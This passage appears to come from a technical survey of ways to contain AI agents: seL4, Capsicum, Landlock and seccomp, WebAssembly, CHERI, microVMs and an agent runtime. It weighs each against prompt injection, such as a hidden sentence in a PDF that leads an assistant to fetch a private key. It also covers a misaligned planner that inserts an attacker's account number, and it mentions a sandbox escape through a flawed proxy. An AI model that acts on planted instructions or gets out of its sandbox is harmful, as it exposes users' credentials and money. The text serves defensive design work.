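Tags protect against text from outsiders, but not against a compromised planner. CaMeL trusts the values in the plan because the planner has read only the user's request. If the planner contains malicious code or its model is misaligned, it can write an attacker's account number into the plan, and the tag will still show a trusted origin. The checker therefore also needs limits on payees and payment amounts, taken from records that the planner can't change.

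seL4 can ensure that every payment passes through the checker, but not that the checker makes the right decision. CaMeL's bug with the lost tags would have caused the same failures in a protection domain of its own. Keeping the language models outside the checker at least leaves a program of ordinary code, which people can test and perhaps verify.

The checker could also reduce the number of prompts by holding the payments until the agent has finished. The user would then see one list with three suppliers, three account numbers and three sums, next to the firm's orders. *Kairos* likewise holds an agent's actions and decides later whether to commit them. Holding payments would not suit a task in which a later step depends on an earlier payment, and the user might read a list of 60 payments no more carefully than 60 prompts.

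## Capability methods on ordinary operating systems

Few people will install seL4 for an everyday task such as summarising a folder of PDFs. Most agents run on Linux, macOS or Windows, where a program starts with all its user's rights. The designers of these systems mainly wanted to protect users from one another. As Anderson (2017) points out in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, people now often need to share something as small as one contact or one calendar.

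A launcher on an ordinary operating system can still remove most of the assistant's rights before the assistant reads anything. The method determines how close this comes to a real capability system and how much code has to be correct.

### Capsicum

Ordinary Unix file descriptors fall short of capabilities because a program that holds one can still open other files by path. The program can also change a file's permission bits through a read-only descriptor. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) fixed both problems for FreeBSD, a Unix-like system.

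A program enters capability mode by calling `cap_enter`. The kernel then refuses any request that relies on a global name, such as an absolute path, another program's process number or a network address. Child processes inherit this mode, and no process can leave it. The program can still use the descriptors it holds. Each descriptor can have its own set of rights, chosen from about 60 in the original design. A program can remove these rights but not add to them.

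A harness for the folder-and-report job could start like this, with error handling left out:

```c
cap_rights_t r;
int papers = open("/papers", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
int report = open("/summary/report.txt", O_WRONLY);
cap_rights_limit(papers, cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_LOOKUP, CAP_READ, CAP_SEEK));
cap_rights_limit(report, cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_WRITE, CAP_SEEK));
cap_enter();
```

It would also connect to the model before the last line. After that line runs, it can still open `paper3.pdf` relative to the `papers` descriptor. If the hidden sentence gets the model to request the private key by its full path, the kernel blocks the request. The kernel also blocks a path that starts with `..` to leave the folder.

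Some programs need few changes to use Capsicum. Watson and colleagues sandboxed the network tool tcpdump with about ten lines of code and the Chromium browser with about 100. Chromium's sandbox on one other platform took 22,000 lines.

A tool that runs shell commands is harder to support because starting a program normally requires its path and the paths of its libraries. Most commands therefore fail in capability mode unless the launcher supplies those files as descriptors. FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)* lists a helper library, libcasper, that can open files or network connections for sandboxed programs. Capsicum is not part of Linux, macOS or Windows.

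### Landlock and seccomp

Linux has Landlock, which any program can use without administrator rights and which restricts a process's existing rights instead of replacing them. Its rules allow certain actions on a folder and everything below it, or on a network port (Salaün 2026, *Landlock*). For the folder-and-report job, the rules might let the assistant run programs in `/usr`, read `/papers`, write to `/summary` and connect to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

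A process can add further layers of rules but never remove one, and its children inherit them all. If U is what the user account allows and L₁ to Lₙ are the layers, the process may do only

U ∩ L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ.

Ordinary shell commands still work under these rules, but a command that tries to read the private key gets an error, even if the model wrote the command. Salaün recommends granting access to narrow folders. In this example, read access to the whole home folder would include the key.

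Landlock's network rules specify a port but not an address, so the assistant could send the PDFs to any server that accepts connections on port 443. Programs still open files by path name, so an outsider who can influence a path can choose among all the permitted files. Landlock does not take away descriptors a process already holds, so a launcher could come close to Capsicum by forbidding the assistant to open any of the user's files and passing it the PDFs as descriptors.

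Older kernels support fewer kinds of Landlock rule. Salaün's sample code drops any restriction the running kernel doesn't support, and if Landlock is missing altogether, the program continues without it. This keeps software working on old machines, but a user could believe a restriction is in force when it isn't.

Another Linux feature, seccomp, can block the many system calls a program never uses, any of which might expose a kernel bug. The filter can't tell whether a program is opening the report or the private key, because the path is stored in the program's memory and the filter sees only its address. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes.

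*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp for AI agents. Both enforce rules known in advance. When a decision depends on what the program does, seccomp pauses the system call and a supervisor program decides. If the assistant asks to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address, checks its copy and opens the connection itself, so the assistant can't pass the check with one address and then substitute another.

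The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a job, for example by cutting off network access once a coding agent has installed its packages and starts running tests. It can restrict web requests by host, method and path, though for encrypted traffic the sandboxed program has to trust a certificate that lets the supervisor read the requests.

Wang and Zheng's method also lets a designer split a job into stages with different rights. The text extractor could read the PDFs without a network connection and send the text through a pipe to the assistant. The assistant could reach its model but not the folder. Like the separate reader component on seL4, this split would limit what a hostile extractor could do, but it would not stop the hidden sentence from reaching the assistant.

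In the Sandlock tests, a sandboxed command took about 6 milliseconds, and Docker, a common container system, took 44 times as long. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Sandlock will not run on kernels that lack the Landlock features it needs, but it trusts the whole Linux kernel and excludes kernel bugs from its threat model.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a program format for running website code in browsers, and it also works outside them. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can't make system calls. It can call only the functions that its runtime, the program that executes it, provides. A standard set of these functions, called WASI, handles files much as Capsicum does. The runtime opens certain folders in advance, and the program can open files only within them.

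This suits the text extractor. A developer could compile an existing PDF library to WebAssembly and have the runtime pre-open `/papers` read-only. An attacker who took over the library could return false text but would have no function for opening the private key or connecting to a server, unless the runtime had a bug.

The full assistant is a poorer fit, because most of the commands it would run exist only as ordinary programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes an agent called IronClaw that runs its tools in WebAssembly and gives them access only to its workspace. These limits don't cover tools that IronClaw calls through servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so someone has to restrict those servers separately.

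### CHERI

CHERI adds capabilities to the processor itself. An ordinary pointer is a number that identifies a place in memory, and a C program can calculate any number it likes. Almatary, Mazzinghi and Watson (2024), in *Case Study*, explain that a CHERI pointer also contains a lowest address b, a highest address t and a set of permissions P. A separate tag bit shows whether the pointer is valid. A program can derive a new pointer only if

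[b′, t′] ⊆ [b, t] and P′ ⊆ P.

This applies attenuation to memory. If a program builds a pointer in any other way, the pointer has no tag and the processor will not use it.

A malformed PDF can make the extractor write past the end of a buffer. On an ordinary processor, this can overwrite neighbouring data and let an attacker take over the program. A CHERI processor stops the program at the first byte outside the buffer. Almatary and colleagues cite Microsoft's finding that 70% of its security bugs involve memory errors. CHERI can also isolate parts of a single process from each other, such as the harness and its PDF library.

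CHERI pointers control access to memory but not to files or accounts, so a fooled model on a CHERI machine could still open the private key. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for these processors, includes Capsicum, so a designer can use both. CHERI requires new hardware, which is only slowly reaching researchers and developers. The Linux port that Almatary and colleagues described was still incomplete.

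### MicroVMs and SideKernel

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down kernel. Hostile code that takes over this kernel must still break out through the virtual machine monitor, the program that provides the machine's virtual hardware. Cloud companies often use microVMs to run customers' code.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) is a microVM sandbox for running Claude Code on macOS. To use it for the folder-and-report job, the user opens a terminal in the folder of PDFs and types `sclaude`. SideKernel starts a new microVM and shares only that folder with it, so the assistant cannot reach the user's private key. A proxy outside the microVM adds the login details to requests for the model, so after the first login the assistant has no credentials to leak.

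If the assistant needs a file from elsewhere, it can request one with the `sk-drop` command, and the user approves or refuses in a macOS window. This works like a powerbox, except that the assistant suggests the file, so the user has to notice if the request is for the private key.

Prasakis accepted several risks to make SideKernel easy to use. The assistant can change or delete every PDF in the shared folder. It can use the internet unless the user turns on a switch that blocks everything except the model service. Any network port it opens automatically becomes available on the host, so a hostile component could serve the user a malicious web page.

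Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes in 23 pass-or-fail tests of file sharing, networking and setup. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. The tests checked for convenient features and did not measure whether an attacker could escape. Prasakis designed and scored them. Nobody has done a formal security review of SideKernel.

The programs around a microVM need as much scrutiny as the microVM itself, as the July 2026 escape through a flawed proxy at OpenAI showed.

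### The methods side by side

| | Unit of grant | Delegation | Revocation | Enforced by | Trusted base | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | File descriptor with rights | Inheritance, or a message through a socket | End the process, or use a forwarder | FreeBSD kernel | Whole kernel, millions of lines | None |
| Landlock and seccomp | Folder, port or system call | Children inherit the limits | A process can only tighten its own limits | Linux kernel | Whole kernel, about 20 million lines | None |
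| WebAssembly | Function or pre-opened folder | The runtime passes handles | The runtime closes a handle or stops the program | Runtime | Runtime and host kernel | For the language's rules, but not most runtimes |
| CHERI | Range of memory with permissions | Copying a pointer | Software finds and invalidates copies | Processor | Processor, plus the system software that sets up pointers | For the instruction set of Arm's test processor |
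| MicroVM | Shared folder or virtual device | The host attaches it | The host detaches it or stops the machine | Monitor and processor | Monitor and, usually, the host kernel | Usually none |
| seL4 | Capability to a kernel object | A message with Grant, or a launcher | One call removes all derived copies | seL4 kernel | About 10,000 lines, plus the servers in use | For some configurations |

Landlock is the quickest improvement for the folder-and-report assistant on a Linux laptop because the assistant's shell tools keep working. A microVM protects better against a hostile component because an attack on the guest's kernel does not immediately reach the host's.

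### Agent libOS

Unlike these methods, Agent libOS, the Python runtime that Zhang built, can express a rule such as "this text may go to the user's employer but not to the public". Besides checking capabilities, it applies a task ceiling, which limits a process to what the current task permits even if its capabilities are broader. An action that sends data must also pass an information-flow check.

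Suppose the assistant still has a capability from an earlier job to write anywhere in the user's home folder. If the ceiling for this task allows writes only to the report, an attempt to change a login script fails. Suppose also that one PDF is confidential. Like FIDES, Agent libOS labels the PDF's text and everything the assistant produces after reading it. The assistant can then send that material only to recipients cleared for it, unless the rules for a recipient allow one-time approvals and a person approves the exact message. The model service counts as a recipient, so the user has to clear it before the assistant can process the PDF.

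Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, and none of the 119 actions was unauthorised. When a simple wrapper around each tool replaced the runtime, 20 of 29 actions were unauthorised. A wrapper that also asked for confirmation let through 20 unauthorised actions out of 64.

Zhang built these wrappers for the comparison and deliberately left out most protections, so their results are weak evidence about real products. Removing parts of Agent libOS one at a time was more informative. Two unauthorised actions got through when processes no longer had separate namespaces, and one got through when child processes no longer received reduced rights.

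A real model also completed 12 longer jobs safely, including one type in which a customer web page contained a planted instruction. This is encouraging, but with only 12 runs, the true rate of unsafe runs could plausibly be as high as 22% (the upper 95% limit).

The trusted base of Agent libOS includes the Python interpreter, the database and the whole host operating system. An MCP tool that runs as an ordinary program has all the rights of the account that started it.

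A permitted program can weaken the checks if it can run other programs. The version-control program Git can do this through its options and settings, so permission to run any Git command is close to permission to run any code. Agent libOS therefore offers a fixed set of Git operations with these features disabled. But if the assistant may also run a Python script, the script can start Git directly and avoid those limits. Running Agent libOS inside a microVM would at least keep such a script away from the rest of the laptop.

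### Adoption

Many people use none of these methods. In Prasakis's informal survey, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents (38%) ran them in a sandbox. Another 35 had never tried one, and 21 of those had never considered doing so. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the rate among all users is probably lower. Current and former sandbox users complained more about setup, networking and file sharing than about speed.

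seL4 demands much more from its users than a sandbox does. It lacks POSIX, the standard interface of Unix-like systems, so Python, Git and the libraries an agent relies on need a compatibility layer or a port. Alhindi's agents on seL4 used MicroPython, which can't run much ordinary Python software.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2027) argue in *safeL4* that microkernels remain mostly in embedded and safety-critical devices because they are slow. They measured 379 processor cycles for one access to an seL4 kernel object on a Raspberry Pi. Their kernel is about 1.9 times as fast on average because it uses Rust instead of hardware to separate components, but this means the Rust compiler must also be trusted. For AI components, delays this short hardly matter compared with the model's response time, and missing software is a bigger obstacle to adoption.

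In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the POSIX interface itself part of the problem. Opening a file, connecting to a network and starting a program are each harmless, but an agent that can combine them can do far more than its task requires. They propose that an agent declare its task in advance and receive only functions that match it, such as one for uploading a finished document. The agent would then not need POSIX, but somebody would have to write a function for everything agents now do with shell commands. AgenticOS is only a design so far.

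CHERI requires few changes to most existing C programs, but it can still confuse programmers. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, gave nine people who knew C an 89-line program to adapt. All had read two introductory guides and could explain what a CHERI capability is. The task required changing the types of five variables, and the compiler gave two warnings. Everyone fixed the first problem, but only six fixed the second. Five were confident that the program would run despite the warnings, but it would have stopped with an error.

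The participants were new to CHERI and had an hour for the task, so experienced teams might do better. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of defence teams, describes a library that needed ten extra lines to set up the build and changes to 39 other lines. According to the study, porting was fairly easy relative to the size of the teams' code, but lower-level software might be harder to port.

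Familiar systems don't guarantee good sandboxes either. Alhindi and Hallett cite an earlier study in which seccomp's usability problems led some developers to build sandboxes that didn't work. Watson and colleagues found significant vulnerabilities in every earlier sandbox they examined for Chromium. Even a perfect Landlock policy depends on the Linux kernel, where people regularly find serious bugs.

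### A Linux guest on seL4

In a mixed design, Linux, the harness and the shell tools run in a virtual machine on seL4, and tools with dangerous rights run outside it in components of their own. For the accounts-payable team, the division might look like this:

| Inside the Linux guest | Outside it, on seL4 |
|---|---|
| Harness, Python and shell commands | Bank tool, with its list of payees and limits |
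| Working copies of invoices | The firm's original records |
| Drafts and notes | Ledger that accepts new entries only |
| Requests to the model | Proxy that holds the key to the model service |

Suppose an attacker takes over the harness and then exploits a bug in the guest's Linux kernel. They can read and change everything in the guest, but they can't obtain the bank's credentials or erase the ledger. They can send the bank tool only requests that the guest was already allowed to make, and the tool can refuse a payment to an unlisted account.

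seL4 treats the whole guest as one component. If the approval and payment agents share a guest, an attacker who takes over its Linux kernel controls both, and the bank tool can't tell which agent sent a request because both use the guest's badge. Each agent that needs firm separation therefore needs its own guest, with its own memory and copy of Linux. Landlock can add weaker limits inside each one.

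The design also adds code that has to be correct. The guest needs a virtual machine monitor, and its disk and network traffic passes through drivers, some of which may need another Linux guest. seL4's security proofs don't yet apply to systems built with the Microkit.

For the folder-and-report job, the mixed design would protect little more than a microVM does. The shell tools need the PDFs as ordinary files, so the designer has to copy them into the guest, where hostile code can read them. The main gain would be a much smaller kernel beneath the guest. The design is more useful when an agent does complicated work but needs only a few dangerous rights, such as making payments or publishing software.

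A designer can start with the same division on an ordinary computer by putting the agent in a microVM and the bank tool outside it. SideKernel's credential proxy already works this way. The host's large kernel remains in the trusted base. But if the agent uses a narrow set of requests, the designer could later move the tools to seL4 without changing much of the agent's software.
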